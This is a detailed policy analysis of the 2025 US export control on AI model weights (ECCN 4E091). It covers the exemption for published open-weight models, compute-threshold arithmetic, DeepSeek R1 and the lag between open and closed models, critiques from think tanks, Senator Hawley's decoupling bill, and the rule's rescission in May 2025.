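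This example follows the text of Note 2, which compares the number of operations used in training. The preamble describes a different test, which exempts closed models if they are "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model. The two tests can give opposite results. If the Note 2 figure is 2 × 10^26, a company with excellent secret methods might use 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that outperforms every open one. That model would be exempt under the note but not under the preamble's test. An inefficient company might use 3 × 10^26 operations and produce a closed model weaker than the best open one. That model would remain controlled under the note, although the preamble's reasoning gives no grounds for controlling it.

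#### An open model trained with little computing

Note 2 becomes harder to apply when an open-weight model reaches high capability with few operations. The note's last sentence provides that, for the sake of certainty, the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". BIS did not explain how to combine this with the instruction to use the most efficient published methods.

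Suppose the Note 2 figure stands at 1.5 × 10^26, and an American company has a controlled closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A new open-weight model then beats both the closed model and all earlier open ones. Its developer used only 4 × 10^25 operations, thanks to a new training method that it published along with the weights. The Note 2 figure could now be any of three numbers:

- 4 × 10^25, if the exporter simply applies the most efficient published method. The closed model stays controlled.
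- 1.5 × 10^26, if the last sentence means that the existing figure can never fall. The closed model stays controlled.
- A much higher number, perhaps 5 × 10^26, if the last sentence means that exporters should ignore the new method and estimate what older methods would need to match the new model. The closed model drops out.

The second reading seems closest to the note's wording, since a figure that "should not decrease" would stay where it was. The third is closest to BIS's stated purpose, because under the other two the government would presume denial for weights inferior to those anyone could download for free. The choice of reading also affects the limit on further training of open-weight models, which would be 2.5 × 10^25 under the first, 3.75 × 10^25 under the second and 1.25 × 10^26 under the third.

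The result might also depend on whether the developer published its method. If it released the weights but kept the new method secret, the most efficient published methods would still be the old ones, and the estimate would be 5 × 10^26 even without the last sentence. A developer that fully explained its method could therefore free fewer closed models from the control than one that released only the weights.

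The rule also left uncertainty about benchmarks, because it did not name any or explain how to combine their scores. The entry refers to an aggregate, while the section on classification requests refers to an average, which is only one way of aggregating. An overall score can also miss dangerous specialties. A closed model with unusual skill in virology would have dropped out of the control as soon as the Note 2 figure exceeded the number of operations used to train it, even if no open-weight model came close to it in that field.

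### Deciding whether the exclusion applied

A company that wanted to rely on Note 2 could classify its own model, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a testing body within the Commerce Department) and the Department of Energy. It could instead submit a classification request, asking BIS to confirm how the rules treated the model.

The first route depended on the government. The entry refers to technical opinions "should such opinions have been published", so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not promise to publish any. Its questions and answers on the rule covered deadlines, chip quotas and data-center approvals, but gave no method for classifying a model. If neither guidance nor an opinion existed, a cautious company would have had to ask BIS. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested this to clients who found the idea of measuring a closed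 model against published ones daunting.

A developer of an open-weight model needed neither route, because it only had to show that it had published the weights. A company that trained a published model further could rely on the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 operations without any benchmark comparison, but needed the Note 2 figure to go higher.

### Models trained outside the United States

BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), so that companies could not avoid 4E091 simply by training abroad. The rule brought foreign-made weights under the EAR if they met the description in 4E091 and a developer had produced them with advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. BIS reused older language about products of a "plant" or its "major component", and explained that chips, servers and related equipment counted as major components of the plant where a developer makes weights.

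The control had a wide reach abroad because BIS considered it impossible to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips and related equipment, and had found that many foreign developers used chips and equipment made with US technology. A developer could not avoid the control by later fine-tuning the model on other hardware or by quantizing it (storing the weights less precisely to save space). Foreign weights that fell under the EAR did not always require a license, since the same exclusions and exceptions applied as for American weights.

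BIS used a "red flag", a published warning sign that exporters should look into, to address the reverse situation, in which a foreign company trained its model in an American data center. Handing finished weights to a customer inside the United States is not normally an export, but the customer might send them to its foreign parent. BIS therefore expected a cloud provider that helped train a controlled model for a company based outside the 19 places to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider was to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. BIS warned that a provider might otherwise have aided a violation. ArentFox Schiff thought this could become "a vast expansion of the EAR", depending on how the next administration treated it.

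Suppose an Indian company trains a model in Mumbai with 2 × 10^26 operations, on Nvidia chips that are subject to the EAR. The Note 2 figure is 8 × 10^25. As long as the company keeps the weights closed, they fall under 4E091, even though no American took part in the training. The company may run the model in Mumbai and sell hosted access worldwide. To copy the weights to its own data center in Singapore, it needs a US license, and BIS will presume denial because the company is headquartered in India. A French company with an identical model could copy the weights to its own Singapore data center under License Exception AIA if the site met the storage conditions.

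If the Indian company then posts the weights on a public website, 4E091 no longer applies to them. The company can copy the file to Singapore, and anyone in China can copy it too. If the model is also the best open-weight model and matching it would take 2 × 10^26 operations, 4E091 also no longer covers any closed model trained with fewer operations, including any held by American companies.

The company might still have had trouble training the model. Buyers of advanced chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that, without BIS's permission, they would not rent the chips to companies based outside the 19 places for training 4E091 models. Approved data-center operators accepted a similar ban, which also barred them from training such models themselves outside those places. A model still in training has not been published, even if its developer has promised to release it. The clause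 on intentional publication protected posting the weights, but BIS did not state whether it also protected the training beforehand.

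## Why published weights were left out, and whether the reason held

BIS left published weights out of 4E091 for two reasons. Published technology already falls outside the EAR, and BIS judged that open-weight models, at their level of ability in January 2025, did more good than harm. The legal reason holds as long as the regulations don't change. The policy judgment depended on how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, and a Chinese model released five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register cast doubt on how large that gap was.

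### The legal reason

The Bureau of Industry and Security said little about the legal reason. It wrote in the preamble that it would not require a license for open weights, "consistent with its general practice", and cited NTIA's 2024 report, a policy study with no detailed analysis of export law. It mentioned the definition of "published" only later, when describing the notes to 4E091. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released two days before the rule's publication, said that the rule would not hinder anyone from publishing open weights.

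BIS could have made an exception to its general practice for weights, as it already had for some firearm files, which it kept under control after publication. The legal position therefore explains why the new control would have excluded open-weight models by default, but not why BIS chose to keep that default.

The legal and policy reasons also cover slightly different sets of models. WilmerHale's client alert *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) said the exclusion would apply to many open-weight models, depending on their license terms. A model that anyone may download but not redistribute might not count as published, even though its benefits and dangers would be much the same as those of a model with freer terms.

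Later commentary sometimes gives a third reason for the exemption. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* links it to the fact that published weights are practically impossible to contain. BIS used that fact to justify strict treatment of closed weights, since a single diverted copy could spread anywhere, but not to justify exempting open ones. The two arguments are compatible, because a control on copying can only work before the weights are public.

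### The policy reason

BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Together with other agencies, it also assessed that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It said this was because developers had trained the open models with less computing power, and because closed developers had secret methods that got more capability out of the same amount of computing power.

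The absence of open models above 10^26 is a weaker reason for the exemption than it seems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that no existing model met the threshold for the new control. If closed models had not reached 10^26 either, the absence did not distinguish open models from closed ones, and meant only that the exemption would make no difference at first.

BIS then described the benefits of publishing weights. Small, independent groups could study whether models were safe and trustworthy and work on defenses against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that needed expertise the leading AI developers lacked. BIS gave the example of translation software, saying that small companies had used open-weight models to make many of the best applications. Governments and outside researchers could also examine the models for risks and develop ways to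 reduce them.

BIS wrote that, by comparison, a closed model's capabilities could be used only by its developer, people who negotiated with the developer or a deployer, and people who stole the model. This understates hosted access, on which the rule placed no new restrictions. A small company can also build a translation product on a hosted model. The benefits that require having the weights are narrower: studying a model's internal workings, altering it without the developer's permission, and running it on private data without sending that data to anyone.

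BIS concluded that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license outweighed the risks "for now". It promised to keep monitoring open-weight models and to assess what action might be necessary if the risks grew.

### The premise that depends on the date

The policy argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Published weights have large economic and social benefits, some of which closed models cannot provide.
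2. The gravest risks begin with the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations.
3. Open-weight models have not reached that generation, and they trail the best closed models.
4. The benefits of open-weight models therefore outweigh their risks at present.
5. BIS should therefore not require a license for them now, but should keep watching.

The second premise is a forecast. BIS wrote that existing models had already shown "concerning capabilities", and that government experts expected models at 10^26 to make it much easier to threaten national security. Whether the third premise is true depends on the date. It contains two claims, one about the absolute ability of open-weight models and one about how far they are from closed models. The first can become false while the second remains true.

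Open-weight models could enter the generation that BIS considered dangerous even if their lag behind closed models did not shrink. BIS wrote that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models "by several multiples each year". If that meant fourfold growth, and the largest closed model in January 2025 had used 5 × 10^25 operations, closed models would reach the threshold of 10^26 in July 2025. The starting figure is in line with Perkins Coie's estimate that the threshold was about double the existing maximum. Open-weight models would reach the threshold in July 2026 if they followed exactly one year behind, or in October 2025 if they followed three months behind.

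BIS listed the time gained from a lag among the rule's benefits, as a chance to understand the risks of each generation and develop safety measures before the most advanced weights spread around the world. It did not say how much time this would take. The closest thing to an official figure is in the rule's chip provisions. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, BIS set the limits for approved data-center operators from most countries at roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. This suggests that BIS was comfortable with a lag of about a year, at least for chips.

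### The best estimate in January 2025

BIS gave no figure for the lag in its preamble. The best estimate then available came from Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on governing open-weight models, summarizes Epoch's finding as a lag of about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and adds that Epoch expected the gap to close rapidly.

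Epoch compared models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For a given score, the lag is the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. If a closed model first scores 80 percent on a test in March and an open-weight model first does so in July of the following year, the lag is 16 months.

This method can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. It leaves out abilities that no open-weight model has yet matched, which may well be the ones that take longest. The figures can therefore understate the lag on the hardest tasks.

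Epoch's estimate supported BIS's statement that open-weight models trailed closed ones, but it provided much less evidence about whether the remaining time was enough. Twenty-two months might be enough for the government to test a new capability, consult allies and write a rule, but five months probably would not be, given that BIS and other agencies had spent about a year studying whether to impose the January controls.

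### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. The release came a little more than two years after ChatGPT surprised many people in China, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on Chinese open-weight models.

The closest closed equivalent was OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024 and released in full that December. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, and o1 solved 79.2 percent. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7. DeepSeek had roughly matched o1 four months after its announcement and less than seven weeks after its full release.

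That was shorter than the low end of Epoch's range, and it concerned a new and important type of model. R1 also weakened both causes BIS had given for the lag. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule's method of counting, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Turning the model into R1 took comparatively little further computing. A shortage of computing had not kept DeepSeek far behind, and OpenAI's secrecy hadn't either, since DeepSeek had developed a reasoning method that worked and described it publicly.

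R1 did not show that open-weight models had caught up with closed ones. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, which it released in April 2025. Özcan and colleagues report that in the months after R1, OpenAI and Anthropic released closed models that clearly surpassed their predecessors, and DeepSeek then updated R1 and nearly caught up again. They add that Meta's open-weight Llama 4 fell short of expectations. DeepSeek's success with R1 did not mean that every later open-weight model would trail by as little.

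R1's mathematics and science scores also didn't settle whether it was dangerous. BIS was concerned about models helping with weapons, cyberattacks and other specific threats, and a model can match another at competition mathematics without matching it at those tasks. R1 was therefore much stronger evidence against the idea of a long lag than against BIS's judgment that the benefits of the open-weight models of early 2025 outweighed their risks.

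The release would have had little direct effect on 4E091. On the simplest reading of the rule's benchmark provision, a model trained with so few operations would have left the comparison figure far below 10^26, so the controls on closed models would have stayed in place.

### Why measurements of the lag differ

By July 2025, Özcan and colleagues judged that the gap had narrowed but not closed, and that open-weight models were catching up within a few months.

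Epoch's range and the four-month figure for R1 do not form a single series, because Epoch's range covers several tasks and the R1 figure compares only two models. Three choices account for much of the variation between measurements.

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends partly on the benchmark. A general score combines many abilities, so an open-weight model can score well and still be weak at something that matters for security. Developers can also train their models with well-known tests in mind. When both kinds of model answer nearly every question correctly, the test can't distinguish them and the lag appears to vanish. The width of Epoch's range shows how much results can vary between tasks. The aggregate score in the January rule would have hidden such differences.

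The measured lag also depends on the date, because developers release models at irregular intervals. Suppose closed models first score 60 on a test on January 1 and 70 on May 1, and an open-weight model scores 60 on June 1. The lag on that day is five months. If no better open-weight model appears over the summer, the lag grows to eight months by September 1. If someone then publishes an open-weight model that scores 70 on September 2, it falls to four months. A lag measured on a single day may therefore reflect release dates as much as the underlying trend.

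The last choice is whether to count models that companies have trained but not released. In January 2025, R1 looked almost level with o1 but well behind the unreleased o3. Comparing only released models suits someone choosing which one to use, but 4E091 covered closed weights whether or not the developer offered access to the model. A thief or a foreign intelligence service would presumably want a company's strongest model, even if it had not been announced. When the concern is theft, a lag measured against public models is therefore a minimum, and the true lag is longer by however far the companies' internal models are ahead.

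### What a shorter lag would have done to the control

Under the January rule, 4E091 would have stopped covering a closed model once the best open-weight model had been trained with more operations. If training operations tracked ability, a closed model would therefore have stayed controlled for about as long as open-weight models lagged behind it.

The lag also determined how many models the control could cover at once. Assume again that closed developers quadruple their training operations every year and that open-weight developers follow the same path some months later. Once the comparison figure has passed 10^26, the control covers only closed models trained with more operations than that figure. The largest closed model would exceed it by these amounts:

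| Open-weight lag | Largest closed model's operations, relative to the comparison figure |
|---|---|
| 22 months | About 13 times |
| 12 months | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | About 1.4 times |

The control might have covered several generations of closed models at once if open models trailed them by 22 months, but with a three-month lag it would have covered little more than each company's newest model, and only briefly.

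All of the rule's automatic changes loosened controls. The Carnegie Endowment observed that the thresholds would rise as open-weight models advanced, and Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the basic figure of 10^26 over time as well. No provision lowered the threshold or placed published weights under control when they became more capable. If an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations had turned out to help novices make a biological weapon, the rule would have automatically lifted controls on closed models trained with fewer operations.

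That response was logical, since guarding the weaker files would no longer have prevented anything. But the control would have shrunk as the danger grew. BIS would have had to write a new rule to tighten it, and could not have recalled the copies already in circulation. Its promise to monitor open-weight models included no list of warning signs, no level of risk that would trigger a response and no review date.

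BIS could have issued a rule quickly because, as it noted in the preamble, the Export Control Reform Act allows it to publish a final rule without first proposing it and collecting comments. Finding out what a new model can do and agreeing on a response takes longer. NTIA had hoped to use closed models as an early warning of what open ones would later do, but a three-month lag between the two would leave very little time to act on the warning.

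### Whether a short lag calls for fewer controls or more

One argument is that controls on closed weights become pointless as the lag between closed and open models shrinks. If a rival can download an equally good model in three months, a license requirement delays it by three months at most, while American companies pay for applications and secure storage and lose customers. BIS had accepted much of this reasoning when it declined to control general-purpose models behind the frontier. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, objected on the day the rule was announced, calling the restriction of closed models but not equivalent open ones a "glaring and counterproductive imbalance".

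This argument is persuasive for general abilities such as writing or translation, where a few months' delay hardly affects national security. It is weaker for cybersecurity. If a new closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a six-month lead may give the software's makers time to repair many of them before attackers have a similar model. A stolen copy would eliminate that lead, and the thief could remove the model's safeguards more freely than a customer with hosted access could. So even a short lag can justify protecting closed weights from theft, though it less clearly justifies refusing a license to a careful hospital group in Brazil.

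The opposite response is that the exemption is dangerous if open-weight models lag only briefly behind closed ones. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for exports of closed weights because even one diversion might give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including such a group. If open-weight models become as capable as the closed models BIS feared would leak, it is inconsistent to require guards and windowless server rooms for closed weights while leaving published ones uncontrolled.

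Özcan and colleagues take a version of this view. They warn that, without testing in advance, governments may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its developer has released it and someone has misused it. They acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They would base how openly each model is released on an assessment of its risks, rather than exempt all published weights. Developers could publish models shown to be safe and would withhold or restrict the rest.

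The exemption's safety depends on what open-weight models can do, so a short lag does not prove this case by itself. An open-weight model three months behind the best closed models is harmless if those closed models are harmless. One that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous, even if it gains that ability two years after the best closed models. The lag mainly affects how much warning the government gets.

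Restricting publication is also difficult in practice because the United States is not the only source of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews will have no force unless the government can keep models that fail, including open-weight ones, from the public. It also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's reply that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. DeepSeek's release of R1 gives that reply some support, because anyone abroad could have downloaded R1 even if the United States had blocked every American open-weight release.

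## Objections and rival proposals, January to May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took public comments on the Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025, the day exporters were due to start complying. Its docket listed 67 comments when the period closed (BIS 2025). Much of the wider criticism concerned the chip quotas. The Center for Strategic and International Studies said in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the quotas would hit Malaysia hardest and push other countries to build AI systems independent of the United States. Some critics of the control on weights worried about what it left out, and others thought BIS should not control weights at all.

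### Cheap adaptation of published models

Anyone who downloads a published model can adapt it without paying for the original training. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that this let US adversaries and malicious groups use open models without needing the resources to design their own, and that it was hard to track where the models went.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the military's Academy of Military Science, had built a question-answering tool called ChatBIT by fine-tuning Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record held 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 4 × 10^18 operations by the Diffusion Rule's counting method, which one high-end chip could perform in several hours. Training a model of that size from scratch on a trillion tokens would take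 about 8 × 10^22 operations, or 20,000 times as many.

That ratio exaggerates what fine-tuning can do. A short run can teach a model the vocabulary of a field, but it won't turn a weak model into a strong one. ChatBIT is also poor evidence against the exemption. Training its base model took less than a thousandth of the operations needed for 4E091 to apply, so BIS would not have controlled that model even if Meta had kept the weights closed.

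In its comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, described a different gap, calling China's reliance on open models a way around US export controls. It argued that developers elsewhere adopt the Chinese models and build on them, Chinese companies benefit from that work, and their products become hard to replace in other countries' systems. None of this requires an American open-weight model, so ending the American exemption would not have stopped it. FDD wanted tighter controls on advanced chips and on closed weights that contained American technology, and did not ask for the exemption to end.

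The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, made a point about theft that strengthens the gap objection. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* called stolen weights a potential "compute shortcut" for adversaries and cited an Epoch AI finding that only three of the 29 models trained at the scale of GPT-4 by January 2025 were Chinese. If stolen weights let a rival skip the training, so do weights that the rival may lawfully download.

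Downloading an open-weight model only saves a company from having to train one, however. IAPS pointed out that companies also need large amounts of computing power to deploy models widely. A Chinese company that downloads an American model still needs chips to serve millions of users, and chip controls limit how many it can get. Those limits don't constrain a small group that wants to ask a model a few hundred questions about a pathogen, because it needs far less computing power.

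The best reply to the gap objection depends on who is downloading the model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argued that China may already have powerful closed models, so another open one might add little, while smaller and non-state actors may depend more on public models. NTIA had also seen a potential benefit in restrictions in specific cases, such as models trained on biological data. Exempting every published model regardless of its capabilities is hardest to defend in those cases.

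### A reward for publishing

The Diffusion Rule's foreign direct product rule brought weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips under the EAR, but a developer could avoid the controls by publishing them. CSIS called this an "escape hatch" and expected it to steer countries outside the favored group toward open-source development. It thought China might lead that movement, since it already published more open-source AI than anyone else. The rule was meant to secure the American lead, but it could then help create a rival set of AI technologies.

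Suppose a Malaysian company trains a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips. An Indonesian bank wants its own copy so that customers' data never leaves its computers. If the company applies for a US license to send the weights, BIS will review the application with a presumption of denial. The company can instead host the model in Malaysia for the bank to use remotely, give up the sale, or publish the weights, which would let the bank and every competitor download a copy.

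Most companies would hesitate to give away a model that cost that much to train. The reward would matter more to a government-funded laboratory, a latecomer trying to attract users, or a cloud company that earns money by running models for others. The conditions on advanced chips could also have prevented some releases, since a developer that needed BIS's permission to train such a model might not have received it.

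The effect on Chinese developers is also uncertain. A Chinese company that had trained on US-controlled chips would have had the same reason to publish its weights, but DeepSeek was releasing weights before the rule existed, so its strategy can't have been a response to the rule. CSIS's argument is stronger when applied to customers. A company in Jakarta or Riyadh that can't get the weights of the best closed American models will look at the free ones, and may find the best of those are Chinese.

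American open-weight models could compete with Chinese ones for the same customers, because the exemption left American companies just as free to publish. Just Security counted at least 100,000 models built on Meta's Llama series. The outcome of the competition depended on which companies chose to release strong models.

Abolishing the exemption would have removed the incentive, but it would also have given foreign developers another reason to avoid American chips, as CSIS feared they would. Letting trustworthy buyers in more countries receive closed weights would have weakened the incentive without giving developers that reason, but it would have increased the number of places where someone could steal the weights.

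### A first step toward licensing open models

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to limits on the spread of models. It told BIS that this spread was a resource for American AI, because developers needed global usage data for research and could collect it only if people around the world used their models.

This argument is weaker against the weights control than against limits on hosted access. Companies collect usage data mainly from hosted models, and the Diffusion Rule put no new restrictions on them. The chip provisions might still have made hosted services slower or more expensive in some countries by limiting data centers there.

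A more direct worry for open-weight developers was that licensing closed weights would be a first step toward licensing open ones. Once BIS had a list entry for weights, a threshold and a method of counting operations, it would have most of what it needed to license open models too. BIS had given developers some reason to worry by writing that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks only "for now".

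To extend the controls to open-weight models, BIS would have had to amend the EAR's general exclusion for published technology, not just the note to 4E091, and would probably have had to defend the change in court against free-speech challenges. Developers can also take some reassurance from the history of encryption controls, since the government gradually gave up control of public encryption software after 2000.

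Uncertainty about a stricter rule can affect developers' decisions even if the rule never comes. A developer planning in early 2025 to publish a very large model in 2026 had to commit money to chips, data and staff without knowing whether the exemption would survive. It might have trained a smaller model, or planned from the start to sell hosted access. Weights it had already published were safer, since no later rule could recall the copies. The uncertainty therefore affected the largest future releases. A cautious government would most want the power to stop those releases, and BIS could not have removed the uncertainty completely without giving up that power.

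*AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025) described reports that, by late April, the Trump administration was preparing an order to replace the rule with a more sweeping one. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, proposed sorting models and hardware by risk and intended use, with strict limits on military or surveillance systems and freer movement for tools used in medicine or climate science. He also proposed clear exemptions for academic projects and for open-source development "under defined safeguards". That condition would have made his exemption narrower than the January one, which imposed no safeguards on published weights. General-purpose models are also difficult to sort by intended use, since the same model can summarize medical papers or intercepted messages.

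### Training operations as a measure of danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, supported the Diffusion Rule's general approach. But MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) raised several problems with how BIS chose which models to control. These included progress in algorithms, which lets developers do more with the same computing power, and the focus on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. MIRI also wanted BIS to change how the rule defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones.

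A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because models need less computation to reach the same level of ability. If the most capable model of January 2025 needed exactly 10^26 operations, and better methods cut that requirement to a third every year, a newcomer could match the model in January 2026 with about 3.3 × 10^25. In a December 2025 analysis, MIRI suggested that the requirement might fall by as much as 60-fold a year for developers who are catching up. At that rate, the newcomer would need only 1.7 × 10^24. To keep covering the same ability, a government would have to lower its threshold sixtyfold every year, and after two or three years the control would cover models that a university could afford to train.

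The objection about pre-training is only partly right, because 4E091 also counted later training, though not the operations a finished model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improve their answers by using more of these operations, which Gupta and Reddie (2025) call "test-time computation" in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*. Two users with identical weights can therefore get different results if one has the computing power for much longer reasoning. A control on weights has no obvious way to address this difference, though a control on chips does.

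The clearest mismatch was between the compute threshold and the Bureau of Industry and Security's own example of the danger, a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts design and produce weapons. Such a model can be small. Training one with a billion parameters on a trillion items of data would take about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. 4E091 would therefore not have required a license to export it, whether or not the weights were public.

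The best defense of the threshold is that a developer can estimate training operations before training starts, and two engineers who apply the same method should get similar answers. Tests of dangerous abilities come later and depend on the tester's skill. The rule also partly accounted for progress by releasing closed models from control as open ones caught up. This removed controls that were no longer needed, but it did nothing about dangerous models below the threshold.

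The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed in June that features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing power, should trigger rules for advanced AI, and that those rules should focus on how the company works. This would avoid arguments about individual models and would cover a large developer before it released anything. This approach fits domestic safety rules better than export licensing, which has to identify the item leaving the country. It would also miss a small laboratory with a dangerous biological model.

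### Senator Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a much broader alternative bill on January 29, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, presented the bill as a way to cut China off from "American ingenuity" and stop Americans from subsidizing Chinese development.

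The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) contained three sets of bans:

- **Trade.** From 180 days after enactment, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, or export it to China. Willful violators would face the criminal penalties in the 2018 export control act.
- **Research.** Americans could not intentionally do AI research or development in China, or with Chinese companies, universities or government bodies. They also could not transfer information about AI research to them. Fines ran up to $100 million for organizations and $1 million for individuals, and violators would lose federal contracts and grants. The bill's definition of China for this ban included Hong Kong and Macau.
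- **Investment.** After a year, Americans could not knowingly invest in or lend to Chinese organizations that worked on AI and also helped with military modernization, surveillance or human rights abuses.

The trade ban covered anything that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities, regardless of computing power or danger, and no one could apply for a license. The definition of AI ended with a catch-all for software that uses computation to determine outcomes, collect data or interact with people. Gupta and Reddie, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that this wording covered search engines, weather models and, in effect, all existing software.

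#### Whether the bill covered published models

The bill had no exception for published technology. It used the 2018 act's definitions of "technology" and "export", but its bans would have been separate from the EAR, so the EAR's exclusion for published material would not automatically have applied. The Commerce Department was to write regulations within 90 days and might have tried to add an exception, but an agency has limited room to permit what a statute prohibits outright.

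Just Security interpreted the trade ban as covering both imports and exports of open-source models. The bill's text supports this most clearly for imports. Downloading R1 from a server in China would bring Chinese AI technology into the United States, even though DeepSeek had offered the model to everyone. But the bill did not ban possession or use, so an American company that downloaded R1 before the ban began could apparently have kept using it.

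Hawley's bill was less clear about exports. Gupta and Reddie argued that if an American researcher posted AI code publicly and a listed type of Chinese organization downloaded it, the law would count this as an export. The file would have reached China, but a court would have had to decide whether the exporter was the person who posted it or the person who downloaded it. The same uncertainty had led the government to write a special definition of export for encryption software, but the bill had no equivalent. A researcher might have escaped criminal penalties by showing that the violation was not willful, but the civil penalties did not depend on willfulness. A cautious developer would probably have blocked Chinese users or not published at all.

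The bill's research ban was narrower on this point. Several of its clauses prohibited transferring information "directly" to China or to a Chinese organization, which suggests that it might have allowed developers to release an article or model to the whole world. The same release could still have violated another part of the bill.

The import ban would have caused problems even for companies that never used a Chinese model. Gupta and Reddie found code from engineers at Chinese organizations in PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, and in several other basic tools. American companies already struggled to trace the origins of their software, and they would have had to find out which lines came from China. Gupta and Reddie also reported that 19 percent of American AI publications had a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese ones had an American co-author,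 so the United States might have lost proportionally more partnerships than China under a research ban. They doubted that the small federal enforcement teams could enforce any of these restrictions.

Hawley's import ban would have addressed one weakness of the January rule, which did nothing to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the United States. But it would not have slowed China's developers or kept their models from users in other countries. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where it remained in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview*.

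### Judging models one at a time

Just Security opposed Hawley's approach but did not defend a blanket exemption. It argued that applying export controls to open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them, which would end open access. It also argued that determined foreign users could still get the weights through theft or middlemen, as some already did with chips, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

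It proposed that developers assess each model before deciding how to release it. They would ask what the model could do, whether similar abilities were already available, and who might use them. Most models would remain open to everyone. A model that could help design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers, who would get all its components. An industry body or government agency would oversee the assessments, so that a company eager to publish would not be the only judge of its own model. Özcan and colleagues later developed a similar idea into a system of release tiers.

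This proposal would base the decision on what a model can do and make it before publication, the last point at which anyone can control the weights. It would cover a small biological model that fell below a computing threshold. The assessment would have to include fine-tuned versions, since fine-tuning may make a model harmful even if it looks harmless as released. The proposal would bind only developers whom the US government could reach, so a Chinese company could still publish a model that an American one had to withhold.

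The January rule would have complicated the middle option, releasing weights only to vetted researchers. Such weights are not published, so above the threshold they would have fallen under 4E091. A developer could have sent them to a British laboratory without a license if the storage met BIS's conditions, but sending them to a Swiss or Brazilian laboratory would have required a license, with a presumption of denial. The developer could have avoided both the storage conditions and the license by releasing the same weights to everyone, which is the outcome the assessment was supposed to prevent.

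## May 2025 to spring 2026: the rule is dropped and open models are promoted

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. In practice, closed weights were no longer controlled, but 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Meanwhile, the Trump administration began promoting American open-weight models, which the rule had never restricted.

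### The announcement and its reasons

BIS announced the rescission in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and promised a replacement, without giving a date.

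BIS gave two main reasons for dropping the rule. It said that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not mention model weights, open or closed. Both complaints could apply to the control on closed weights, since companies would have had to pay for secure storage, and who could easily receive the files depended on the same list of 18 partner countries. They do not apply to the exemption for published weights, which cost developers nothing and applied equally to every country.

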